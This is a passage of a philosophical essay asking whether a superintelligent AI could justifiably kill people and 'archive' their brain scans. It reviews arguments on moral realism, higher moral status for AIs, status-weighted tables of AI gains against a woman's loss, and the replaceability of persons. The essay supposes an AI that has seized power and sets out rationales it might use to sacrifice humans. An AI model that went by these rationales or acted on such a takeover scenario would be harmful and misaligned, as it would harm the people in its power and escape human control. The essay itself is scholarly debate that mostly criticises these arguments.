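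This is only moderately strong evidence. Dung himself says it is an open question whether training on just any reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need. It is also hard to say what final goal a system trained in other ways has. If Christiano is right that most minds have messy preferences, an AI might revise its goals quite often, as people do. Häggström considers the possibility that the goals of advanced AIs would settle at one of a limited number of end points, depending on where they started. Even if they did, the end points might not be good for humans.

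Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways greater intelligence might make an AI kinder. Kindness might serve the AI's other goals, the AI might have a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They think all three are insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately design for them.

### Would moral truth be enough?

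Moral realists believe there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover these truths as it discovers truths of physics. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, claiming that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. This is almost true by definition if a genuine moral agent is one that does what it knows to be right. But the conclusion doesn't follow if a genuine moral agent only has to be capable of doing what it knows to be right, as most adults are.

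According to Häggström, the argument requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them makes the agent act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He admits that if it held, much of his case for stable goals would fail, because that case assumes an AI could keep wanting paperclips no matter what it learned. He doubts that it holds, but doesn't think anyone can rule it out.

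The third requirement is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that a person who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists also hold weaker versions, on which the motivation appears only in people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or can be defeated by other motives. Under those versions, an AI could easily judge that it ought to do something and still not do it.

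But Dung argues that even the strongest version of internalism would not make a superintelligence moral. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. A strong internalist accepts that such a professor could exist, but says that he isn't making a sincere moral judgement when he announces that lying is wrong, because a sincere judgement would move him. Likewise, if an AI said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting."

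Dung's argument seems right, but it raises doubts about whether such an AI would have duties. If it can't make a sincere moral judgement, it may not understand moral reasons as a moral agent must. In that case it would be more like the bear than like a murderer, and it would do no wrong by archiving people. If internalism is false, the AI might understand its duties perfectly and not care about them. But one could ask whether a being that could never be motivated by moral reasons is really able to act on them. Philosophers face the same problem with psychopaths, although most people would still want to say that a psychopath who kills someone has wronged the victim.

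Even if a superintelligence would learn the moral truth and act on it, Häggström points out that humans would be safe only if that truth were favourable to them. He cites a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) about what would happen if hedonistic utilitarianism were true, so that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. An AI that followed this theory would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are nowhere near the best arrangement, so the AI would kill everyone. It would also have little reason to keep their scans, since a stored file feels no pleasure and the AI could run happier minds on the same hardware.

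Bostrom proposes a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and about a hundred billion other galaxies go to hedonium. Leaving humans the Milky Way would reduce the amount of hedonium by only about one part in a hundred billion, but a strict hedonistic utilitarian would still think it wrong to give up a galaxy's worth of pleasure for them. The compromise would have to come from people who could still choose the AI's values, and on Häggström's account that would be possible only if the full tall order were false.

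### Van Belle's eight principles

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) tries to guess what morality a superintelligence might have. He assumes that it will be sentient, hold moral beliefs and act on them, so he sets aside most of the dispute about orthogonality. He lists eight principles and says how confident he is in each.

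| Principle | Content | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Recurprocity" | A being can hope that its superiors will treat it as it treats its inferiors | High |
| Increasing morality | More sentient beings could be more compassionate, fair and selfless | Low |
| Increasing moral acuity | More sentient beings could draw finer moral distinctions, for example between individual humans and humanity as a whole | High |
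| Increasing diversity | Superintelligences might differ from each other morally more than humans do, for better and for worse | High |
| Insurance | It is worth protecting older species because they may have qualities that nothing else can replace | High |
| Precaution | It is better to protect a being that can't suffer than to hurt one that can | High |
| Bloodline | Parents, offspring and other family deserve special care | Low |
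| Gradualism | Less sentient species get fewer privileges and resources | High |

Van Belle says he has no empirical evidence for any of these and that the confidence levels are subjective, mostly an invitation to discussion, so it is hard to put much weight on six of the eight being rated "high". The list also doesn't clearly favour humans. If the bloodline principle fails, humans can't claim special treatment for having built the AI, and gradualism would let the AI put its own needs first.

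The insurance principle might give an AI a reason to archive humans. Van Belle thinks the principle would matter most if AIs could not fully reproduce some human experiences because they lacked a biological body. But a scan running on a computer might then lack those experiences too, and the AI would need to keep some living people.

Recurprocity is the most important principle on the list for humans, because it would give even a selfish AI a reason to treat them well. An AI that expects to build something more powerful than itself has to hope that its successor will be kind to it, and Van Belle suggests that it might therefore be kind to humans. Chakrabarti makes a similar suggestion about a norm of sparing one's creators.

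But it isn't obvious why the successor would care how its maker had treated humans. It might be loyal to a cruel maker if it was designed to be, or ungrateful to a kind one. An AI that was confident it would never have a superior would also lack this reason to be kind. If the AI before it could foresee that, it would have little reason to expect kindness from its successor, however it behaved itself. The principle might still hold under uncertainty, since even a very powerful AI could rarely be sure that nothing stronger would ever come along. But people have long been able to wonder whether some superior being would one day judge them, and that hasn't stopped them from keeping pigs in factory farms.

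Even an AI that sincerely followed recurprocity might archive everyone. Under this principle, it should treat humans as it would like its successors to treat it, and its tastes might be very different from ours. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect that artificial persons could split into any number of identical copies and merge them again at will. A being used to this might not mind if its successor switched it off and stored it as a file, and might see no reason for humans to mind either.

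## Could an AI's interests count for more than a human's?

An AI could accept that it had duties to humans and still put its own interests first. People do the same with sheep when they divert a runaway trolley onto five sheep to save one person. If their reason is that humans have greater mental capacities than sheep, an AI with greater capacities than ours could give the same reason for sacrificing us.

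This argument works only if the AI is a moral patient, and an AI that felt nothing might not be one. Philosophers have mostly asked this question about humans with technologically enhanced minds, but much of what they say would apply equally to an AI that had interests.

### Thresholds and degrees

On a threshold view of moral status, every being past a certain line counts equally, however far past it is. The right to vote works this way, since a ninety-year-old gets one vote, just as a twenty-year-old does. The philosopher Allen Buchanan draws the line at being accountable for reasons. We can ask someone with this capacity to justify what she did, and she can ask the same of us, so we ought to reason with her instead of handling her like an object. Buchanan doesn't see how having much more of this capacity would make a comparable difference. On his view, an AI that reasoned better than any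 human would have the same moral status as any other person.

On a graded view, a being's moral status keeps rising as its capacities do. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's version, which weights each interest by the status of the being that has it, so the same amount of suffering counts for more in a being of higher status. Status depends on psychological capacities and potential, and since these could exceed human levels, Kagan thinks status could too.

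In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nicolas Delon says he doesn't see how Kagan can do this without counting the same thing twice. Suppose a man suffers more in a cage than a mouse does, because he remembers being free and dreads the years ahead. The size of his interest already reflects his mental abilities, so multiplying it by a status based on those abilities would count them again. Kagan could avoid this by basing status on abilities that make no difference to how well a life goes, but Delon asks why those abilities would then matter morally.

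Some philosophers combine the two views, so that status rises with mental capacity until a being is a person and then stays level. This fits the views of most people, who care more about chimpanzees than toads but think all humans are equal. It also raises the question of why status would stop rising at about the point humans have reached. Shulman and Bostrom find it a little suspicious to suppose that human-sized minds produce the most moral status for the resources they use. Buchanan could answer that he draws the line at accountability, and humans just happen to be past it.

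DeGrazia argues that beings far above us would have as much justification for thinking that they outranked us as we have for thinking that we outrank animals. Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, points out that this presupposes that Buchanan is wrong to treat all persons as equals. The argument works against someone who says that a woman matters more than a sheep because she is cleverer, since an AI could be cleverer than she is. It is weaker against someone who says she matters more because she can be held responsible for what she does. But most people also think that a newborn baby matters more than a sheep, and a baby can't be held responsible for anything. To include the baby, a threshold theorist has to appeal to something else, such as the baby's potential or its being human.

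### Agar's argument

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than persons, are possible, and that we should avoid creating them because they might be entitled to sacrifice us.

Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, first argues that there could be a threshold of moral status above ours. Two students in an intermediate Spanish class can differ quite a lot in ability, but if one were much better, that student would belong in the advanced class. Personhood might be like the intermediate class. All humans would have equal moral status because the differences between them are too small to matter, but a being that reasoned vastly better could have a higher moral status.

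Agar follows the philosopher Jeff McMahan in thinking that inviolability comes in degrees, so a higher status could make a difference even though people often describe persons as inviolable already. It seems acceptable to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant if nothing else will stop the reactor from destroying a nearby town. So it is presumably right to sacrifice one innocent person if doing so saves enough lives. But it might be wrong to sacrifice a post-person to save that same number of humans.

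A harder problem is that nobody can say what capacity would give a being this higher status. Agar thinks we shouldn't expect to be able to. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the main steps of the proof, as well as repeat its conclusion. Similarly, anyone who really understood the reasoning that sets post-persons apart could do some of it, and would therefore be a post-person. Agar accepts that we would fail to identify the capacity whether or not post-persons were possible.

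Agar argues that levels of moral status above persons are probably possible, based on the levels we already know. Rocks have no status, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more. He thinks the capacity for practical reasoning, like the capacity for mathematics, has no upper limit. If the small range of minds we have met includes three levels, it would be surprising if the endless range above us had no more. We couldn't recognise the next level ourselves, but Agar says we should defer to sincere beings who reason better than we do, just as he accepts from better mathematicians that 0.999 recurring equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

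Agar then argues that post-persons could sacrifice us for ordinary benefits. The nuclear plant case is what he and McMahan call a supreme emergency, where a sacrifice prevents a disaster. Agar contrasts this with a supreme opportunity, where a sacrifice brings a large benefit. Researchers may not kill a patient in an experiment, even if many other people would benefit. This could be because persons can reason about what to do, or because they have the highest status of anyone involved. Only the first would still be true if post-persons existed, and Agar prefers the second explanation. People already sacrifice living things of lower status for those of higher status, as when they feed carrots to rabbits or perform lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human patients.

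He doesn't expect post-persons to compensate us, either. If experiments on monkeys led to an expensive treatment for Parkinson's disease, doctors would treat every human patient before they treated a monkey. He also expects post-persons to find uses for human brains and bodies that we can't imagine, just as humans use many things that apes ignore. One example would be an AI taking brains apart for the information in them.

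Agar calls his argument for higher statuses only moderately strong, and even that seems generous. Rocks have no interests, so the step from rocks to sheep is from no moral status to some. The only known step between beings that matter is the one from animals to persons, and Buchanan's explanation of it doesn't predict another. The examples of experiments on monkeys also don't show why persons are protected. Monkeys have a lower status than the patients who benefit, but they also can't reason about what to do as persons can, so both explanations predict that people will treat monkeys and persons differently. Even if most people accept the experiments, the experiments may be wrong.

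### Wasserman, Hauskeller and Douglas

The bioethicist David Wasserman denies that we should take a superior being's word for its own status. He thinks Agar treats moral truths too much like mathematical ones, which experts can eventually settle, and he considers this view extreme even for a moral realist. Agar relies on the philosopher Michael Smith, but Smith only points to the gradual agreement people have reached on questions such as slavery, women's rights and democracy. These examples support Wasserman's position, since in each case people made progress by treating more humans as equals. Wasserman also questions whether superior beings would likely conclude in good faith that they outranked us, and whether it would be wrong to create them if they did.

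His doubt about good faith is especially relevant to an AI that has already seized power. Agar asks us to defer only to sincere beings, and an AI that wanted the matter in people's bodies would have a motive to say that it outranked them. Slave owners benefited from a similar claim when Aristotle defended slavery by arguing that some people lacked the capacity to deliberate and so needed masters who had it.

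Hauskeller (2013) denies both of Agar's main claims in *The moral status of post-persons*. He sees no sufficient reason to expect radically enhanced humans to have a higher status, and he doesn't think it would be wrong to create them if they had it. He thinks moral status is mostly a convenient way of talking about differences in capacities that strike us as morally relevant. A rock has no status because it can't feel or think, so nothing we do to it affects it. If he is right, counting the known levels of status is a poor way to predict another. We would have to name a capacity and say why it mattered, which Agar thinks humans can't do.

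Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible, but denies Agar's premise that they would leave us worse off overall. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us only in morally justified ways. But people often mistreat monkeys, so even if humans have made monkeys worse off, it doesn't follow that post-persons would make us worse off. The right comparison would be with monkeys living among people who never mistreated them. How well those monkeys did would depend on how much compensation morality required people to give them.

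Douglas also argues that creating post-persons need not be wrong even if it left us worse off. He imagines a world with all the animals that exist now but no persons, and an observer who can decide whether to add persons. They would make life worse for the animals, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it isn't clear that the observer should leave them out. In the same way, the value of post-persons' lives might outweigh the harm to us. The case for creating them would be stronger if some existing people could become post-persons.

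This second argument is about whether to create such beings, so it is of little use to people who already live under one. The point about compensation is more useful to them. If an AI of higher status owed compensation to the people it harmed, it would have a reason to avoid harms it couldn't make up for, and it's hard to see how it could compensate someone after taking her brain apart.

*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* summarises a reply to Agar by the philosopher Ingmar Persson, who thinks that we could have no moral objection to being sacrificed, since the post-persons would only be doing what morality requires. Agar answers that justice requires putting the worst off first, and that we would probably be the worst off in a world shared with post-persons. That is a reason not to create them. But once they exist, the same principle would seem to protect us from them, and Agar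 never quite explains why post-persons who cared about justice would not follow it.

### Schwitzgebel's three routes

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel considers three ways a being might matter more than a human. The simplest is to have much more of something that already matters. If pleasure and pain are what count, this could be a machine capable of vastly more happiness than a person. If the ability to reason about duties is what counts, it could be a machine that reasons about them better than people do. Others value friendship, creative play and productive work, and an AI might conceivably surpass humans in those as well.

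Egalitarians object that we don't rank humans this way. A man with intense mood swings doesn't deserve more consideration than his placid sister, and a philosopher doesn't matter more than a plumber because she reasons better about duties. If everyone above a certain level of these capacities is equal, an AI far above that level would be our equal too.

Schwitzgebel sees two ways around the objection. An AI might have so much more of some capacity that it differed from humans in kind, as in Agar's Spanish school. Or it might have the same formal status as a human but much more at stake. Utilitarians often say that a human and a mouse count equally in principle, but would still save the human over the mouse because they think a human's experiences are richer. The second seems much easier to defend because it doesn't require abandoning equality.

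A being might instead have a capacity that humans lack entirely. A sea turtle can feel pain but can't understand cryptocurrency or consider whether to follow an ethical norm. Humans can do all of these things, but there may be some further capacity that we can't imagine, just as the turtle can't imagine ethics. People who think moral status depends on only one thing can deny that such a capacity would matter. But if moral status depends on several things, as pluralists believe, there is no clear reason to think that humans have them all.

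An AI's interests could count for more than a human's, but this would be hard to use as a justification. If an AI told a man that it had to scan him because it had a capacity he couldn't understand, he couldn't tell whether this was a good argument or an excuse. He also couldn't tell whether the capacity mattered morally or was merely unusual.

Schwitzgebel's third route is that AI persons might be hard to count, which would make it difficult to apply the attractive idea that each person should count once. An AI might split into a hundred copies, let them live separately for a while, and then merge some of them back together. Schwitzgebel calls such a being a "fission-fusion monster". It may have no correct number of votes or shares, and we might reasonably treat it as one person for some purposes and give it more weight for others. A huge entity might also have about as much mental activity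 as several humans without dividing cleanly into separate minds. It might deserve more weight than one human even if no part of it had a higher status.

One reader of Schwitzgebel's post rejects ranking altogether. The reader points out that in the tradition that says God made humans in his image, dignity is given equally to everyone, regardless of their capacities, and that Buddhism, Daoism and the African ethic of ubuntu also resist such rankings. People who accept one of these views have a good reason to deny that an AI could outrank them, but they would still have to consider how much the AI stood to gain or lose.

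### Super-beneficiaries and super-patients

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two kinds of being that might have stronger claims than ours. A super-beneficiary gets far more well-being than a human would from the same resources. A super-patient has a higher moral status, so its interests count for more even when they are no larger than a human's.

Shulman and Bostrom mostly discuss super-beneficiaries, which need fewer controversial assumptions. An AI might think thousands of times faster than a human, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. It might also need fewer resources to stay alive. If the energy that supports a human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might enjoy that life more, too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave humans pains more intense than their pleasures because a fire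 can end an animal's chances of reproducing in moments, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers could design a mind without this imbalance.

Suppose the weight of an interest is its size multiplied by the status of the being that has it, and that humans have a status of 1. An AI can gain something by destroying a woman's brain, and she would lose 40 units of well-being if it did.

| AI's status | AI's gain | Weighted gain | Woman's weighted loss | Which is larger? |
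|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 40 | The AI's gain |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 | The woman's loss |
| 41 | 1 | 41 | 40 | The AI's gain |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 40 | The AI's gain |

In the first row, the AI is a super-beneficiary, and its interests outweigh hers without any higher status. If it gains only 1 unit, its status has to be more than 40 times hers. If it gains 10 units, still much less than she loses, a status more than 4 times hers is enough.

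Humans could therefore have the same moral status as an AI and still be owed less. DeGrazia tentatively defends a view on which all sentient beings have the same status, but some are owed more because they have more or stronger interests. This view rules out super-patients, but a super-beneficiary's interests could still take priority over a human's. The size of the AI's gain also depends on how we count minds. If it splits into a hundred copies and each gains 1 unit, the total gain is 100 units if we count the copies as a hundred beings, but perhaps only 1 if we count them as a single being that has the same experience a hundred times.

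The AI's alternatives also matter. If it could get 99.9 units by taking apart a lifeless asteroid instead, destroying the woman's brain would gain it only another 0.1, and its status would have to be more than 400 times hers for that gain to outweigh her loss. An AI with the resources of many galaxies would often have such an alternative, although someone who simply adds up well-being would still favor destroying her brain for the extra 0.1 if the AI's status were high enough.

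The arithmetic assumes a common scale for humans and AIs, which may not exist. If a unit measures pleasure, an AI that feels nothing gains zero, however many paperclips it makes. If a unit measures the satisfaction of preferences, we can't work out the AI's gain from its choices, because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change what it chooses. Even if we saw every choice the AI made, we wouldn't know whether it wanted paperclips more than the woman wanted to live. Methods that give every agent an equal say would avoid this problem, but they might give a digital thermostat as much say as a person.

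Many people would also reject the calculation because they think the woman has a right not to be sacrificed for a larger total. A surgeon may not kill a healthy man and use his organs to save five patients, even though the five together would lose more than he would. On this view, neither a gain of 100 units nor a status of 41 is enough to permit the AI to destroy her brain. Even people who think rights can be overridden in an emergency might object, because the AI is pursuing a benefit, not preventing a disaster.

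Rights of this kind don't settle every conflict, though, because humans might starve without anyone attacking them. Shulman and Bostrom consider a tax-funded universal basic income to make up for jobs lost to AI. If digital minds had an equal claim to it and could copy themselves quickly, an equal payment might fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead weighed benefits to humans and digital minds equally, it would spend most of the money on digital minds, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

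Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%. Someone who only wanted to maximise total well-being would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Because advanced AI could make the world astronomically rich, most humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything for themselves. It seems sensible to agree to this in advance, but an AI that had already taken everything would have much less reason to agree.

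### Bernard Williams and loyalty to humans

If an AI had a better claim than a human, could humans still justifiably side with the human? In his essay "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams defends a preference for humans and denies that it resembles racism or sexism. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, Williams thinks that racists and sexists have no good answer when asked what race or sex has to do with the matter, whereas "it's a human being" is a real reason for saving a stranger instead of a dog.

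The philosopher Julian Savulescu replies that this answer may seem compelling to us only because we belong to the group it favours, just as "He's white" may seem compelling to a white supremacist. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) calls it "noxious bigotry" to exclude AIs from equal concern because they aren't of our species, if they are like us in every relevant psychological and social way and might be our friends. He thinks two beings deserve different treatment only if there is some relevant difference between them, and he doesn't accept species as one.

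A defender of Williams could say that loyalty doesn't always require such a difference. A father may rescue his own daughter before a stranger's without believing that she matters more in herself. Shulman and Bostrom mention that most countries are more generous to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. But they warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppression. If the loyalty depends on living and working together, it might also extend to AIs that had become part of our communities. An AI that had cared for an old man for years could be closer to him than a human on the other side of the world.

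This kind of loyalty seems a defensible reason for humans to resist. If an AI came to take a woman's brain apart, her brother wouldn't have to compare their moral status before trying to stop it. Another reader of Schwitzgebel's post argues that if a mutation turned cows into brilliant conspirators against us, we would feel entitled to exterminate them. That goes too far as a general rule, since there might be a gentler way to stop the cows. But people may defend themselves against equals as well as inferiors, and it would be strange if they weren't allowed to do the same against a superior.

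But loyalty gives a reason only to those who share it. The father's loyalty to his daughter gives a stranger no reason to prefer her, and human loyalty to humans gives an AI no reason to spare them. If "it's a human being" is a good enough answer for us, an AI could just as well answer "it's an AI". So Williams might show that humans would be right to fight an AI that wanted to archive them, but not that the AI would be wrong to archive them.

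### Priority in rescue and permission to harm

Higher moral status would most plausibly matter when someone can't save everyone. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* describes a rescuer who can save either a human or a cognitively superior post-human, and doesn't know whether the post-human's status is higher or only equal. Saving the human would be wrong if the post-human's status is higher, but saving either is permissible if their statuses are equal. Saving the post-human is therefore the only choice the rescuer can be sure isn't wrong.

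The argument is valid but doesn't easily carry over to AI, because it assumes that the post-human's status is at least equal to the human's. An AI might have no status at all, and a rescuer who let a child drown to save a computer that felt nothing would have made a dreadful mistake. Schwitzgebel (2023) warns that if we treat AIs of uncertain status as persons, we may sacrifice real human interests for beings whose interests don't justify it, and if we don't, we may do them a terrible wrong.

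Even if an AI deserved to be rescued before a human, that would not automatically make it permissible to harm the human. A hospital with only one ventilator may give it to the patient who will benefit most, but it may not take the other patient's lungs. An AI that was short of power might likewise be entitled to keep itself running before it powered a shelter for humans. But archiving those humans destructively would mean taking their brains apart, which goes far beyond giving them lower priority.

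Higher status could also protect the AI more without protecting humans less. If McMahan is right that inviolability comes in degrees, saving a certain number of human lives might justify sacrificing one human but not one AI. That doesn't imply that the AI may kill a human whenever doing so would benefit the AI. Agar needs a further claim to reach that conclusion, which is that persons are protected from sacrifice because nobody involved has a higher status.

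This claim seems doubtful. Vets sometimes test a treatment on a few dogs to help other dogs, and many people accept this even though they would never allow such an experiment on humans. On Agar's explanation, sacrificing dogs for other dogs should be as wrong as sacrificing people for other people, because no being of higher status need benefit. People who accept the experiment presumably think that dogs lack something that persons have, such as the ability to refuse. If an AI of higher status appeared, humans would still have that ability and could refuse to be scanned.

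The same is true of her claim to control access to her mind. A biologist who fits a tracking tag to a sleeping bear probably doesn't violate its privacy, because a bear has no interest in who knows where it has been. The woman does have an interest in who knows about her, and she keeps it when she meets a more intelligent being. An AI of higher status might have stronger reasons to scan her than a human would, but it would still have to justify doing so without her permission, even if she never noticed.

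## What gives a human life its value, and could a record keep that value?

How much archiving people would destroy depends on what gives their lives value. If an AI killed the ten thousand people of a town and kept scans of their brains, a nonhuman assessor with no ties to anyone on Earth might care about how well those people's lives had been going, about the people themselves, about humanity and its culture, or only about what the people knew. The scans would contain no happiness, but they might contain nearly all of the knowledge. It is harder to say how much of a person or a culture they would save.

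### Well-being and replaceable lives

An archive of unrun scans saves none of the happiness the townspeople would have had. But someone who cared only about total well-being might not mind, as long as the AI replaced the townspeople with equally happy beings.

In *Taking Life*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2011) calls this the replaceability argument and discusses it as a defence of eating meat. The Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen claimed that pigs benefit more than anyone from people's taste for bacon, because without it there would be no pigs. On this argument, a farmer who kills one contented pig and raises another has made up for the first pig's lost pleasure. The argument follows from what Singer calls the total view, on which we should maximise well-being even if that means creating beings who wouldn't otherwise exist. Animals are then like cups that hold well-being, and breaking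 one doesn't matter as long as its contents go into another without spilling. A scan that is never run would record a person very accurately but hold no well-being, so it could not replace them in this way.

One could avoid this conclusion by counting only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. Singer rejects this view because of a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A pregnant woman refuses a harmless pill that would cure a defect in her fetus. Another woman conceives a child with the same defect, although she could have had a healthy child by waiting three months. Both women seem to have acted equally wrongly, but the second woman's child can't complain, because that child would never have existed if she had waited. To explain what she did wrong, Singer thinks we have to count the better life that a different child would have had.

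In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, Jeff McMahan (2025) replies that Parfit's example doesn't support replaceability. Each of Parfit's women has one child whatever she does, whereas replacing someone means creating an extra being. McMahan compares saving a twenty-year-old, who will then live to eighty, with creating a new person who will live to sixty. Both acts add sixty years of good life, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to do each.

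Singer doesn't think people are replaceable. Someone who sees herself as existing over time has wishes about her future, such as finishing her studies or staying alive, and killing her frustrates those wishes. A creature with no idea of its own future has no such wishes. A commenter on Singer's chapter doubts that the line is so clear, since even a cow walking toward greener grass wants something it can only get by staying alive. This objection might help humans if an AI that planned across millions of years decided that human plans were too short to count. If any wish about the future is enough, the length of the plans wouldn't matter.

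The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's wish to live, newly created preferences should be able to outweigh it too. Singer answers that creating a preference just to satisfy it has no value. Nobody makes himself thirsty merely because there is plenty of water. Singer compares a new preference to a debit in a ledger, and satisfying the preference only cancels the debit.

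McMahan thinks this answer fails. Everyone starts life with no desires, so if satisfying a desire only cancelled a debit, the best possible life would only break even. Since every life contains some disappointments, it would always be wrong to have children. Singer saw this problem and added a kind of value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, which love, knowledge and pleasure might have. McMahan replies that this makes people replaceable again. If the value of a child's life can outweigh the child's future disappointments, the value of enough new lives can outweigh one woman's wish to go on living.

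McMahan's objection seems right, and it would be serious for people under an AI's control. A farmer might replace one pig with two, but an AI with enough computers could create billions of happy minds for each person it killed. McMahan thinks our reason to respect a person's interest in living is far stronger than our reason to create someone new, but creating enough new people could still outweigh it. He therefore relies on a moral constraint against killing innocent people, which isn't absolute but which he thinks would rule out replacing a person in any situation likely to arise. An AI that could create billions of minds might come closer to an exception than anyone has so far.

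### Dignity and price

An assessor who valued the townspeople themselves would not accept equally happy replacements. Immanuel Kant holds in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything has either a price or a dignity. An equivalent can replace something with a price, as one ten-pound note can replace another, but something with dignity has no equivalent. Kant thinks rational beings have dignity because they are capable of morality, so creating two new people would not make up for killing one, however good their lives were.

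Kant also thinks that some human qualities have only a price, meaning that something else could replace them. Skill and hard work have a market price, and wit and imagination have a price that depends on people's taste for them, but keeping a promise on principle has a worth of its own. A brain scan might preserve a surgeon's skill or a comedian's timing in great detail, and a collector would probably want exactly these qualities, but a scan that isn't run can't keep a promise.

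Kant's argument covers only rational beings, but the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping any existing thing of value, even if we could replace it with something more valuable. He distinguishes valuing a thing as the particular thing it is, as a visitor might value an old stone bridge, from valuing it because of our own relation to it, as a widow values her wedding ring. In both cases we value the thing for more than the amount of value in it. He also briefly considers the idea that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything. The bias isn't absolute, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* makes clear, so Cohen could accept demolishing the bridge if there were a strong enough reason.

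The outside assessor could value the townspeople as the visitor values the bridge, though not as the widow values her ring. It would then have a reason to leave them alone even if their replacements would be somewhat happier. It wouldn't have to oppose archiving. If a flood were about to sweep the bridge away, photographing every stone would be sensible, but the photographs wouldn't justify demolishing it. Likewise, scanning people whom nobody can save is very different from killing them for their scans, unless a scan preserves the person, in which case nobody has been replaced.

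Cohen's critics accept many of his examples but explain them differently. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who wants to maximise value can count a thing's historical significance as part of its value, so a new bridge may be worth less than the old one. But the bridge's history then counts as only one part of the total value, and a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it.

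Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we have reason to conserve valuable things because we become attached to them and severing those attachments is painful. This fits the wedding ring well. But it would give an AI little reason to spare the town if the AI could kill everyone painlessly and at once, because nobody would be left to feel the loss. Most of us would think that leaving nobody alive made things worse, so attachment probably isn't the whole explanation.

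### Humanity and its culture

If the AI did the same to every town, humanity might end as well. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die, many horribly, even if humanity never goes extinct. The difference seems to be that, without extinction, others will survive them.

In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) compares two explanations of why humanity's survival matters. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other, which Frick favours, is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as a natural wonder might be. On this view, the right response is to sustain humanity.

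If only happy lives matter, stored scans are worth only the happiness they might one day produce. If humanity itself has final value, an archive might be worth a great deal, but only if it counts as a way for humanity to survive. Frick leaves open what survival involves. According to *'Humanity'*, most people, when pressed, don't think humanity is just all living humans, and seem to see it as more like a corporate body that exists independently of its members. A football club, for example, can outlast all its players. But if the club stops playing and its secretary keeps the records in a cupboard, most supporters would say the club had folded, even if someone might revive it later. An archive of everyone's brains might similarly contain every language and song without anyone speaking or singing them.

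The value of an archive also depends on what one thinks is bad about extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, considers "equivalence views", on which extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for instance through billions of deaths. People who hold such a view would ask only whether the archive made those deaths less bad. On "further-loss views", the end of humanity is an additional loss, and an archive that could restart humanity might reduce that loss. "Pro-extinctionists", who think it would be better if humans no longer existed, might prefer the AI to delete the files.

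An outside assessor might have little reason to care about the species. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species will come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons, but he expects them to favour extinction eventually. The assessor could recognise these attachments without sharing them.

### Frozen cells and whole brains

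Suppose a wildlife vet kills the last female of a rare rhino species in order to freeze her cells. Twenty years later, another team uses the cells to clone a calf, carried by a surrogate from a more common species. The calf has the dead rhino's genes but doesn't know the way to her waterhole. It is a new member of the species, and the old rhino is still dead. The vet may have helped to save the species, but she did nothing for the rhino she killed.

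The vet might have needed only a small piece of skin from the rhino's ear. An AI that only wanted to save the human species could likewise take blood from several thousand people and let everybody go. It would need brain scans only if it wanted information that isn't in the genes.

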